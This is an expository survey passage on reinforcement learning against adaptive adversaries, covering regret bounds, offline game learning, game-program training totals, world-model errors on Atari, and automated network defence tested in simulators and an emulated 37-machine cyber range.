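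Arora's algorithm picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable model compatible with the data. It waits for the opponent to settle, then keeps that policy for a limited number of episodes. The limit doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. The algorithm switches early if new data contradict the model, because otherwise one bad choice could last for a fixed share of the run. Policy regret grows as √T, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate. However, the bound contains a very large constant. With ten situations, four actions and 20 possible observations for each side, and a two-step window for detecting errors, the term for the game's complexity is about 256 million for each step of an episode.

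Smoothness excludes an opponent who always finds the exact best reply, because that reply can change completely when the other player's strategy changes slightly. If a player shows rock slightly more often than paper or scissors, the best reply is always paper, but if the player slightly favours scissors instead, the best reply is always rock. This matters little in a zero-sum game, because no learner can get more than the equilibrium value against a perfect replier, and it can already learn to reach that value. The theory offers less for an intruder who plans ahead imperfectly, or who wants something other than the defender's loss.

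### A demanding benchmark

An opponent who never reacts can also cause large regret if the benchmark is demanding enough. Liu, Wang and Jin construct a game with one state, in which both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time at each of H steps. The learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's move at the last step, and nothing at earlier steps. Before each episode, the opponent chooses all H of its moves by coin toss, and after the episode it shows the learner the full list. Because the tosses are independent, no learner can win more than half the episodes on average.

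The benchmark is the best policy in hindsight, which can use everything that happened earlier in the episode. When H is 20, the opponent's first 19 moves form one of 524,288 possible openings. Someone who already had all K lists could write a table with the right last move for each opening. The table fails only when episodes share an opening but end differently. As long as K is below 2¹⁸, or 262,144, the chance that any other episode shares a given episode's opening is less than a half, and even then the table can list the right move for the more common ending. Following the table therefore wins at least three quarters of the episodes on average, and the learner's regret is at least K/4.

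In general, regret in this game is of order min{K, 2ᴴ}. For H = 20, 2ᴴ is 1,048,576, so regret can keep growing in proportion to K for about a million episodes. At five seconds a step, those episodes would take more than three years. Seeing each list afterwards does not help the learner, because the next list is independent of it.

However, the table would not help anyone predict the next episode either. Winning half the time is also the equilibrium value of this game, so the learner could not have expected to earn more. The theorem shows that the benchmark is unreasonable for long episodes, but it does not show that choosing moves at random is a good way to attack a network.

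Another result in the same paper is more worrying for a defender because the opponent follows a real pattern. It keeps one fixed policy, which depends on what has happened so far in the episode. To win, the learner must play a secret sequence of actions, one at each step. The opponent tracks whether the learner has made a mistake and gives no sign of it until the end. Although a simple winning policy exists, finding it takes at least on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. The learner sees the complete state of the game throughout, but it can't see the opponent's record of whether it has made a mistake. Similarly, a defender could have perfect sensors on every machine and still not know whether an intruder had noticed the defences.

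The positive results in Liu, Wang and Jin require the opponent to reveal its whole policy after each episode, including what it would have done in situations that did not arise. Regret then grows as √K in either of two cases:

- The benchmark contains only policies that look at the current situation and step. The opponent may then do anything.
- The benchmark includes policies that use the whole history, but the opponent draws its own policies from a small set. The learner does not need to know the set in advance, and regret grows with its size.

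An investigation after an intrusion usually recovers some of the intruder's moves, but not the full policy. A captured copy of an automated attack program would come closer to revealing it. Even with full disclosure of the policy, computation remains a problem. The paper proves that a fast algorithm that succeeded in general would also give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which computer scientists think very unlikely. This holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent's small set of policies.

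### Learning from a fixed log

A company may also have records of earlier incidents, and learning from them exposes nobody to new mistakes. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner computes a policy from a fixed log and cannot collect more data.

When there is only one agent, the log needs to cover just one good policy, which means it contains the situations and actions that policy would produce. The learner can then use *pessimism*, which means estimating each action's value from the log and subtracting a penalty that is larger when there are fewer relevant records. Actions that are rare in the log get low scores, while the penalty for a well-covered good policy is small. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the good policy without having to find out how good the alternatives are.

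In a game, a log of two good policies playing each other is not enough to learn from. It contains no record of what happens when either player does something else, so the learner cannot tell whether the opponent has a better reply. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show this with two games in which each player has two actions. The version below keeps their rewards but uses actions from network defence.

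| Defender's action | Intruder's action | In the log? | Defender's reward in game 1 | Defender's reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | Strike fast | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Isolate the server | Move slowly | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitor the server | Strike fast | No | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor the server | Move slowly | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the equilibrium of game 1, the defender isolates, the intruder strikes fast, and the defender receives 0.25. In the equilibrium of game 2, the defender monitors, the intruder moves slowly, and the defender receives 0.75. The log contains both pairs of actions, but it would look the same in either game.

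A pessimistic defender assumes the missing combination has a reward of 0 and isolates the server. This guarantees 0.25 in either game, but falls 0.5 short of the equilibrium value if game 2 is the real one. Monitoring risks a shortfall of 0.25 in game 1. The best compromise is to choose each action half the time, which limits the shortfall to 0.125 in both games. More records of the same three combinations would not reduce this limit.

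Cui and Du show that the log must have *unilateral coverage*. It must cover the defender's equilibrium policy against every possible intruder policy, and the intruder's equilibrium policy against every possible defender policy. They prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. In a one-step game with ten actions on each side and a single equilibrium action for each player, the log must cover 19 of the 100 action combinations, and the defender does not know beforehand which 19 they are.

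Given that coverage, the algorithm computes the values twice. The first calculation, for the defender, subtracts a penalty from the values of poorly recorded combinations. The second, for the intruder, adds a penalty instead, because the intruder wants the reward to be low. The algorithm returns the defender's policy from the first calculation and the intruder's from the second. It needs on the order of C·S·A·B·H³/ε² recorded episodes, where C measures how unevenly the log covers the required combinations. If a combination makes up 10% of the steps in the required play but only 1% of the log, C is at least 10.

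Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, reduce the product A·B to the sum A + B. Their algorithm is simpler. It estimates one game from the whole log, whereas Cui and Du's splits the log into parts and computes a first set of reference values from one of them. Both algorithms set each penalty partly according to how much the value of the next situation varies in the records, so a combination with predictable results can get a smaller penalty than an equally rare one with erratic results. Yan and colleagues attribute the smaller bound to their method of analysis. The number of recorded steps needed is of order

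C·S·(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

with a slightly more lenient version of C. They prove a matching lower bound up to logarithms. Cui and Du independently reached A + B with a different algorithm, although their bound is larger by a factor of the episode length.

With 1,000 situations, ten actions on each side, a horizon of 20, an ε of 1 and a C of 10, the formula gives 1.6 billion recorded steps. One network would take about 250 years to produce them at five seconds a step. If the formula used the product A·B instead, the number of steps would be five times larger.

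These methods have one advantage when the adversary changes, which is that they use the log to learn the rules of the game, such as what happens when an intruder tries a stolen password on an isolated machine, rather than the intruder's habits. A record from five years ago is still good evidence if the machines behave as they did then, even if every intruder has since changed tactics.

But the log has to include the intruder's actions, which network defenders often cannot see. Coverage is also poor, and more years of recording do not fix this, because the defender's usual policy determines which defences appear in the log and intruders tend to avoid routes they believe are guarded. Attacks that nobody has tried do not appear at all. A company's own testers can fill some of these gaps by staging the missing attacks, provided they think of them.

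### Opponents with limited memory, resources and skill

The lower bounds show only that some opponents are hard to learn against, and nobody has shown that real opponents resemble the ones in these proofs. Real intruders and poachers are probably much less capable, because they forget things, run out of money and make mistakes.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues show that learning can fail even against an opponent who remembers only the last round, because the opponent's own moves can carry information forward. Suppose an intruder switches from email attacks to stolen passwords after one failure, and then follows the rule "if I used passwords last time, use them again". The intruder looks back only one encounter, but that failure affects every later choice. The memory limits in Nguyen-Tang and Arora and Arora exclude this behaviour, because their opponents respond only to the learner's recent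 policies and not to their own past moves.

To make learning possible again, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues assume that the effect of older events fades exponentially. If the effect halves with each round, once the last nine rounds are fixed, anything earlier can change the probability of an action by only about 0.1%. This assumption describes gradual forgetting well, but it excludes an intruder who leaves for good after finding a decoy, because it doesn't allow any event to reduce the probability of an attack to zero. Even a short memory can be hard to learn about. With 16 combinations of actions per round, one of their bounds contains a factor of about 17 million when the learner tracks five past rounds.

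An opponent with few resources may have only a few methods and still be hard to learn against. In another construction from Liu, Wang and Jin, the opponent picks one of H simple policies at random in each episode, and the learner sees only the opponent's actions. Regret is still of order min{K, 2ᴴ}/H, which can reach about 52,000 for 20 policies and 20 steps. An opponent with few resources also attacks less often, so the learner gets fewer samples. A company that suffers one serious intrusion a week would need about 770 years to collect the 40,000 episodes in the most favourable estimate for the ten-situation game.

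An opponent's limited skill is a better reason for optimism, because an equilibrium policy does at least as well against a clumsy opponent as against a perfect one, without having to predict the opponent's mistakes. Trying to exploit those mistakes brings back the sampling problem and can leave the defender exposed to a more skilled intruder.

Data, such as records of how poachers respond to patrols, are needed to tell whether real opponents react smoothly and forget at a steady rate. A defender can also check part of this directly by keeping one policy unchanged for a while and watching whether the opponent's behaviour settles. If it never does, guarantees that assume a fixed reaction to recent policies do not apply.

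## Benchmark measurements: interaction used, and interaction saved by learned models

The theorems describe the hardest problems of a given size. Games let researchers measure how much practice actual programs have used, because a computer can run millions of games at no risk and count every move.

### Training totals in games

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a version given only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, so that is about 11 million steps. The true figure is higher, because an untrained network plays at random and its games can last thousands of moves.

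DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network takes the screen image as input, learned Atari video games one at a time. It played against each game's built-in program, without self-play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compares its agent after 100,000 steps with DQN after 500 times as much data, or 50 million steps per game.

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a three-day run of 4.9 million games and a 40-day run of 29 million with a larger network. The conversion from games to steps below uses 150 moves a game, the typical length given in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019). It excludes the program's search, which in the three-day run used the exact rules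 of Go to simulate how play might continue 1,600 times before each move. Counting those simulations would raise that run's total from 735 million steps to about 1.2 trillion.

Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five, which plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI (2019) reports a total of about 45,000 years of play. The program acts 7.5 times a second, each time choosing an action for every member of its five-player team.

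The totals for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, are less certain. DeepMind, as quoted by bit-tech, said each agent in an early version experienced up to 200 years of play in a league where agents played one another. For the final version, gwern, a writer on machine learning, quotes a figure of 16,000 simultaneous matches for each training agent over 44 days. If those matches ran at normal game speed, each agent would have played for about 1,900 years.

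| Program | What the total counts | Steps | Time at the game's own pace | Time at five seconds a step, as in the example network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw board | Self-play, moves by both sides | 11 million | No fixed pace | 1.7 years |
| DQN | Play against one Atari game | 50 million | 39 days | 8 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | Self-play, moves by both sides | 735 million | 9 years at 0.4 seconds a move | 116 years |
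| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play, moves by both sides | 4.4 billion | 55 years at 0.4 seconds a move | 690 years |
| AlphaStar, early version | One agent's play in the league | At least 10 billion | Up to 200 years | At least 1,600 years |
| OpenAI Five | Self-play, one step per team decision | 10.7 trillion | 45,000 years | 1.7 million years |

These totals were enough for the methods of their day, but none is a minimum. More practice did help OpenAI Five, which lost to professionals in 2018 after about 10,000 years of play and beat the world champions in 2019 after 45,000. The 45,000 years include practice under older rules, because the game's publisher kept changing the game and the developers adapted the trained network more than 20 times instead of starting again. OpenAI conceded that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

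### The learned-model loop

A program can replace some of this play with practice inside its own predictions. Most such programs follow the pattern of Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990:

1. The agent acts in the real setting under its current policy and stores every sample.
2. A predictor, usually a neural network, learns from the stored samples. Given a situation and an action, it predicts the next situation, the reward and whether the episode ends.
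3. The agent practises inside the predictor. Starting from a stored situation, the policy chooses an action, the predictor supplies the result, and the policy chooses again. A run of such steps is an *imagined rollout*.
4. The agent updates its policy from the imagined rewards.
5. The agent returns to the real setting. Its new policy leads to new situations, and the new samples correct some of the predictor's mistakes.

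On the example network, 100,000 real steps would take about six days and 1,000 intrusions. Imagining one 15-step rollout from each real step would add 1.5 million steps, or 87 days of practice, without another intrusion. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the model is accurate enough for the agent to learn its whole policy in imagination and real interaction is needed only to build the model.

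Later systems differ in what they predict and how they use those predictions. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, still searches before each move but learns a substitute for the rules. It compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how that list will change and what reward will follow, without having to predict the screen image.

Such a predictor learns slowly from rewards alone, because many steps bring none. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for small amounts of data, also trains the predicted latent state to match the one computed from the real next screen, so the predictor can learn from every step.

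Dreamer agents, including Du and Kiekintveld's network defender, also predict latent states. They use these predictions to train a policy on imagined rollouts, and the trained policy acts without searching ahead. Other agents, such as DIAMOND, predict the screen image instead.

### Results at 100,000 steps

The standard test of learning from little data is Atari 100K. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is 111 minutes of play and roughly the practice time of the human tester whose scores serve as the comparison. Researchers convert each result to

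(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score),

so that 0 means random play and 1 means the human's level. They usually report the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all runs, because a few easy games can produce enormous scores.

The table combines results from Schwarzer and colleagues with those from Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*.

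| Agent | Year | Practises or plans inside a learned model? | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 2019 | No | 0.183 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 1.020 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Yes | 0.487 |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 1.045 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Yes | 0.641 |
| Simulus | 2025 | Yes | 0.990 |
| ITC | 2026 | Yes | 1.092 |

ITC, which Kim and colleagues made by adding one step to Simulus, has the highest score. Models that predict the next screen often make objects vanish or split in two. ITC reduces these errors by either copying each part of the next screen from somewhere on the current one or generating it from scratch.

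BBF, the model-free agent of Schwarzer and colleagues, is almost level with ITC although it is three years older. Much of its saving comes from using each sample more often. BBF makes eight updates per step played, while DQN makes one every four steps. So much reuse normally makes a network overfit its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of the network. It also learns from the next ten real rewards at a time at first and from three later, which carries information about a late reward back to earlier actions sooner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient. But when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without the other changes, the predecessor's performance collapsed.

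After about two hours of play, BBF roughly matches DQN after 256 hours in one comparison and after 500 times as much data in another. By these figures, better model-free learning cut the practice needed by a factor of 140 to 500. In the tabular theory, too, model-free methods can come close to model-based ones.

However, BBF does learn to predict its own future latent states, much as EfficientZero does, and removing that part of its training made it substantially worse. BBF never trains on experience generated from these predictions, so their benefit must come from what the network learns about the screen while making them.

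More computing can replace some of the remaining practice. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks. At two updates a step, this raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 and took about eight times as much computing. A single network of similar total size took 14 times as much computing and scored 0.72. For a defender who sees one serious intrusion a week, needing fewer intrusions is well worth eight times the computing.

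An agent with an average near 1 can still play some games much worse than a person. BBF beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games. It scored 33,427 in Road Runner, where the human scored 7,845, but only 40.5 in the exploration game Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 156.6% of human level and a median of 71.3%. The better predictor also varies by game. In the scores that *Simulus* (2025) collects, DIAMOND beats DreamerV3 132.5 to 31.1 in Breakout but loses 19.7 to 648.7 in Bank Heist, where random play scores 14.2.

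Private Eye and Freeway are hard because rewards are rare. In Freeway an agent scores only when it gets across a road, and random play almost never does so within the limit. DyMoDreamer needed a special setting that made its early actions less random. A predictor cannot supply a reward that the agent has never seen, so practice in imagination does little for a defender that has not yet stopped an intrusion.

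The separate agents in the table also share nothing between games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one model for all 26 games and reached 110.4% of human level, using about half the storage of 26 separate models of a similar kind.

### How prediction errors grow with the horizon

The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits the damage that prediction errors can do. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent knows them exactly, and the predictor never misjudges the probability of any next-step event by more than ε. The predicted value V̂ of any policy then differs from its true value V by at most

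|V̂ − V| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

A wrong prediction can affect all later reward, which totals at most 1/(1 − γ), and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which a prediction can go wrong. With γ at 0.95 and an error of 1%, the value can be off by 3.8 out of a possible 20. With γ at 0.99 and the same error, it can be off by 99 out of 100, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a sharper limit that grows less than proportionally with ε. The reason is that an imagined rollout can leave the true course for the first time only once. The chance that it has done so by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. If all later reward is then wrong, the total error is at most

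γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)],

or 3.2 out of 20 in the first example and 50 out of 100 in the second. The next table gives this limit as a share of the largest possible total reward.

| Effective horizon | Error of 0.1% a step | Error of 1% a step | Error of 5% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
| 20 steps | 1.9% | 16% | 49% |
| 100 steps | 9% | 50% | 83% |

The survey describes error as growing quadratically with the horizon, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the growth linear, because they use different units. When ε is small, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error in total reward, but it also doubles the largest possible total, so the error as a share of that total only doubles.

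The *Note* adds that popular model-free methods often scale worse with the horizon when they search for a good policy. It suggests that learned models have a bad reputation because developers train them to reduce the wrong kind of one-step error. In the tennis-like Atari game Pong, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a predictor that erases it makes a tiny average error in the picture but gets the rest of the rally wrong.

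Kim and colleagues measured one-step errors in Craftax-classic, a survival game on a grid of tiles. Their predictor got every tile of the next screen right 51% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get ten screens in a row right about once in 800 attempts. Yet the agent trained with it earned 72.5% of the maximum reward, against 65.0% for human experts, so most of the errors cannot have mattered much to its decisions. The lemma must also hold in the worst case, where every error matters.

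Accuracy was 65% on screens without creatures and 38% on screens with them. The creatures move at random, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong about their next move. An intruder's next action is also uncertain, but the intruder has a reason to choose the action the defender least expects.

### When training exploits the model

The lemma assumes that the predictor is equally reliable everywhere. A real predictor is reliable mainly in situations like those in its records, and training shifts the policy towards actions the predictor rates highly, including those it overrates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Q-learning's maximum over noisy estimates causes a similar bias, which grows with the number of options. The bias is about 1.5 standard deviations of the error with ten equally good options and about 3.2 with 1,000. In the example network, a predictor with few records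 of reboots might wrongly forecast that rebooting the database server always ends an intrusion. A policy trained in that model would reboot constantly and score well there, but would fail against a real intruder who came back with a stolen password.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models inside successful agents can replace the real game. They trained five agents with the usual loop, froze each finished model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. They then tested both the original and new policies in real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

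| Agent | Policy from the usual loop | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies did worse in at least 22 of the 26 Atari games for every agent tested. DIAMOND was left out because of the computation it requires. When Lu and colleagues let an outside policy play inside the frozen Pong models, balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-air. The agents' own policies had produced consistent images because each was trained together with its model.

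The Pong comparison used one training run per agent, but the drops are too large and too consistent to be luck. The experiment does not show whether the new policies exploited the models' errors or just reached situations the models predict badly. In either case, learning a whole policy in imagination fails with these models. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model in the usual training loop mainly produces variations on recent real experience, while fresh samples keep correcting it. When they froze the model partway through training, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, which only partly supports this explanation. For a network defender, correcting the model with fresh samples requires more real intrusions.

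Developers have three common remedies. The simplest is to keep imagined rollouts short and start each from a real, stored situation. The survey mentions limits of fewer than ten steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a ten-step rollout has a 90% chance of staying on the true course, and a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance. The agent must still estimate everything after the cut-off from its learned values, which have errors of their own.

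Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of predictors trained separately on the same records. If the agent picks a member at random for each imagined step, its policy cannot rely on one member's mistake. Disagreement among the members also indicates where the records are sparse, and a developer can subtract a penalty from the imagined reward based on that disagreement. Suppose five predictors give a reboot scores of 10, 9, 3, 2 and −4, and all five give isolating the server a score of 3. The reboot has the higher average, 4, but its standard deviation is about 5. If the penalty equals the standard deviation, the reboot's score falls to about −1 and the agent isolates the server.

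Like the pessimistic methods for fixed logs, the penalty discourages good actions that are missing from the recorded data. It also misses errors that all the predictors share. If no recorded intruder has attacked the backups, all five may agree that none will, which makes the prediction look certain.

### Knowledge from pretrained models

A person starting a new video game already knows that balls bounce and cars are dangerous. A model trained on large collections of text or images could give an agent some of this knowledge before its first trial.

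*LLM-Explorer* (2025) uses a language model to guide which actions an agent tries. Adding it to DQN improved results in 13 of 15 Atari games and raised the mean score by 37% and the median by 14%. The largest practical gain was in Freeway, where DQN rose from 18% of human level to 70%. Other gains were large only in relative terms, such as Alien's rise from 0.26% of human level to 0.59%. The experiment compares scores after the same amount of training, so it does not show how many trials the language model saved. DQN is also a weak baseline by current standards.

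Lu and colleagues used the pretrained vision model SAM2 to find the ball in 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, and gave errors around the ball extra weight while training the predictor. For four of the five designs, policies trained inside the resulting models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher with no additional play, but the best still averaged −1.0. The researchers had to specify that the ball mattered. They also chose the amount of extra weight using the same test scores they report, which probably inflates the reported gains.

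Go gives a rough idea of how many trials human knowledge can replace. Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert players. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or about 1.6 million games of self-play if the pace was steady. A defender will never see that many intrusions, so starting with human knowledge would help it much more. A language model may have learned from descriptions of many published attack methods, but not from methods that intruders have kept to themselves. Atari scores cannot show how much that gap matters, because people have written about these games for decades.

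### The opponents in these benchmarks

Many Atari games have no opponent. In those that do, such as Pong, the opponent is a program that does not adapt to the agent, so a predictor can learn its behaviour the same way it learns how the ball bounces. Schwarzer and colleagues made the games less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, and BBF still performed well. This kind of randomness tests the environment gap but not the opponent gap.

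In Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft the opponent does adapt, but it is a copy or relative of the learner, and the developers can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play can settle on a terrible strategy that works when played against itself, because both sides visit only a narrow range of positions. He thought backgammon's dice protected TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions, and noted that researchers had found the problem in draughts and Go. The AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also cautions that strategies discovered in self-play may not work against people.

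OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program won 99.4% of them, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. Teams played an average of just over two games each, so most had little chance to study the program and return with a better plan.

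## Trials in emulated networks: automated cyber defence

Game programs can practise so much because a computer restarts the game whenever they lose. Cyber defence researchers have built copies of company networks so that programs can practise in the same way, cutting off servers and losing databases without harming anyone. These copies range from simple diagrams that a computer updates hundreds of times a second to real software running on dozens of machines, and the more realistic ones allow less practice.

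### From simulator to live network

Abstract simulators need the least computing power of any copy of a network, and practice in them is fast because they run no real software. Yawning Titan, a widely used example, represents a network as points joined by lines, and an attack on a point succeeds with a set probability. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in Yawning Titan for between 500,000 and 2.5 million steps, depending on the size of the network, and repeated each training run 25 times. *The MAL Simulator* describes a more detailed program that tracks hundreds of attack steps, such as guessing the password of a particular machine. Two defenders practised in it for 2 million training steps each in about two hours.

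An *emulated network* consists of virtual machines, which are complete computers that run as programs on larger ones. They have real operating systems and services, with flaws that real attack tools can exploit. The defender reads actual log files, and its command to isolate a server changes the network's settings. This realism makes emulation slow. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports that an emulated episode takes minutes, while a similar simulated one takes milliseconds. At five seconds a step, as in the example network, 2 million steps would take about 116 days on one copy of it.

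Some researchers use an emulated network to make a simulator more accurate. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) describes using an emulated copy of a 64-server system to set the parameters of a simplified mathematical model. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes software that automatically generates a simulator from data collected in the emulated network, which cuts training from days to minutes. A simulator generated this way leaves out any behaviour missing from the data.

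Other test networks add physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that moved a defender from a simulator to such a network, with some success but only after extensive engineering. The most realistic setting is a live network with its own users and intruders.

| Training setting | What is real | Cost of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Nothing; people write the rules | 2 million steps in about two hours |
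| Simulator fitted to an emulated network | The recorded data behind its rules | Minutes of training, plus the time to record |
| Emulated network | Software, flaws, alerts and delays | 2 million steps in 116 days on one copy |
| Live network | Everything, including users and intruders | Real outages and losses, and intruders decide how often to attack |

Each move towards a live network narrows the environment gap, but the opponent gap may not narrow, because the experimenters supply the attacker in every setting except the live one.

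### Faults in the copy and faults in the task

A program trained to defend a copied network can fail on the real one even if every machine was copied perfectly. Hicks and colleagues use *virtualisation gap* for the difference between the copied network, users and attackers and the real ones, and *modelling gap* for faults in how developers turn network defence into a learning problem. Developers have to decide what the program observes, what its actions do, how to divide continuous activity into steps and how to score the results. Training on a live network would remove the virtualisation gap, but these decisions could still be wrong.

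Many simulators give the defender what participants in Hicks and colleagues' workshop called "magic" observations, such as a list of the machines that an intruder controls. No monitoring tool can reliably produce that list, so a policy that depends on it will not work on a real network.

Bates and colleagues examined a fault in how simulators divide time. In each step of Yawning Titan, the attacker normally moves first, then the defender, and then the simulator calculates the reward. Suppose the attacker captures a third machine and the defender restores one in the same step. The reward counts two captured machines, although the attacker briefly held three and, on a real network, might have copied data from all of them. McFadden and colleagues' defender lost 55 points when the turn order was reversed, which exposed a related fault.

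Bates and colleagues' own score is the higher of the two counts, three in this case. They used it to compare different rewards. On average, defenders lost the fewest machines when the reward was +1 if the attacker held no machines, −1 if it held all of them, and 0 otherwise. The usual rewards, with separate penalties for each action and each captured machine, produced worse defenders.

Modelling faults belong to the environment gap because they concern what the program can sense and control. The virtualisation gap overlaps both the environment gap and the opponent gap, since it covers copied machines and copied attackers.

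### Where the 66% figure comes from

Writers on cyber defence often cite a success rate of 66% to show how much performance is lost between simulation and emulation. The figure comes from *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) and measures the success of attackers. Du and Kiekintveld cite it in explaining why they trained their defender without a simulator.

CybORG can run the same scenario as a simulation or on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Standen and colleagues tested it on a scenario with three machines: the attacker's own, a gateway and an internal Windows server. The attacking program had to take full control of the Windows server, which required at least seven correct actions, and no defender opposed it. The researchers trained 21 programs in the simulator, for up to 2,500 attempts of at most 20 steps each, then ran each program ten times on the virtual machines. The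 programs succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs.

The programs' success rates varied widely around this average. Almost half succeeded every time, and four never did. If "almost half" means ten, the other seven succeeded in 39 of their 70 runs. One program failed because it omitted the command that routes an attack around the firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had probably learned to rely on a detail of the simulator's observations that was missing from the emulator's. Other failures may have happened only because attack tools do not always work.

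The 66% is therefore evidence about the environment gap in one very small network. It doesn't measure the opponent gap, because there was no opponent, and Standen and colleagues left training defenders to future work. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) calls direct transfer to an emulated network an open challenge.

### A trial with 37 machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a much larger scale. They used the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a facility for security exercises. The emulated network had 37 machines, including mail, payroll and file servers and 16 staff computers. In some episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and connected to other machines.

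An automated attack tool called Lore started from one machine and had two hours to spread. In its Guided setting, Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its Exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly and could use more methods.

Every 30 seconds the defender could power off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The defender's penalties were based on ratings of how much each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability mattered. For the payroll server, the penalty was 7 a step once Lore had captured it, 5 a step if the defender powered it off and 2.5 a step if the defender blocked it. Powering it off reduces the penalty by 2 a step if this prevents a capture, but adds 5 a step if the alarm was false. It lowers the average penalty only if Lore would otherwise capture the server in more than 5/7, or 71%, of such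 cases. For blocking, the threshold is 36%, provided the block works.

The alerts were much less reliable than that. Software translated them into possible attack steps, such as an attempt to use a flaw in a particular machine. Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker and found that each possible attack step appeared falsely 1.7% of the time without simulated staff and 3.3% of the time with them. The simulated versions of the network had about 260 observable attack steps on average, so at the 3.3% rate eight or nine would appear falsely every 30 seconds.

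Nyberg and colleagues trained two defenders for 2 million steps in the MAL Simulator, since the emulated network was too slow for training. One trained with perfect alerts, and the other with 1% of attack steps appearing falsely and 1% of real ones missing. A third followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert, and a fourth did nothing. Five people experienced in analysing logs also defended the network for one episode each, using the same two actions. The table gives the average total cost over two hours, from 134 episodes in all.

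| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, with staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned with perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned with imperfect alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | Not tested | 2,956 | Not tested | 2,875 |

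The defender trained with perfect alerts came last in every condition. It stopped attacks well but reacted to far too many false alarms. Against the Exploratory attacker with staff present, its penalty for captured machines was 1,815, almost the same as the human defenders' 1,806. But its penalty for its own shutdowns and blocks was 12,456, compared with 1,069 for the human defenders.

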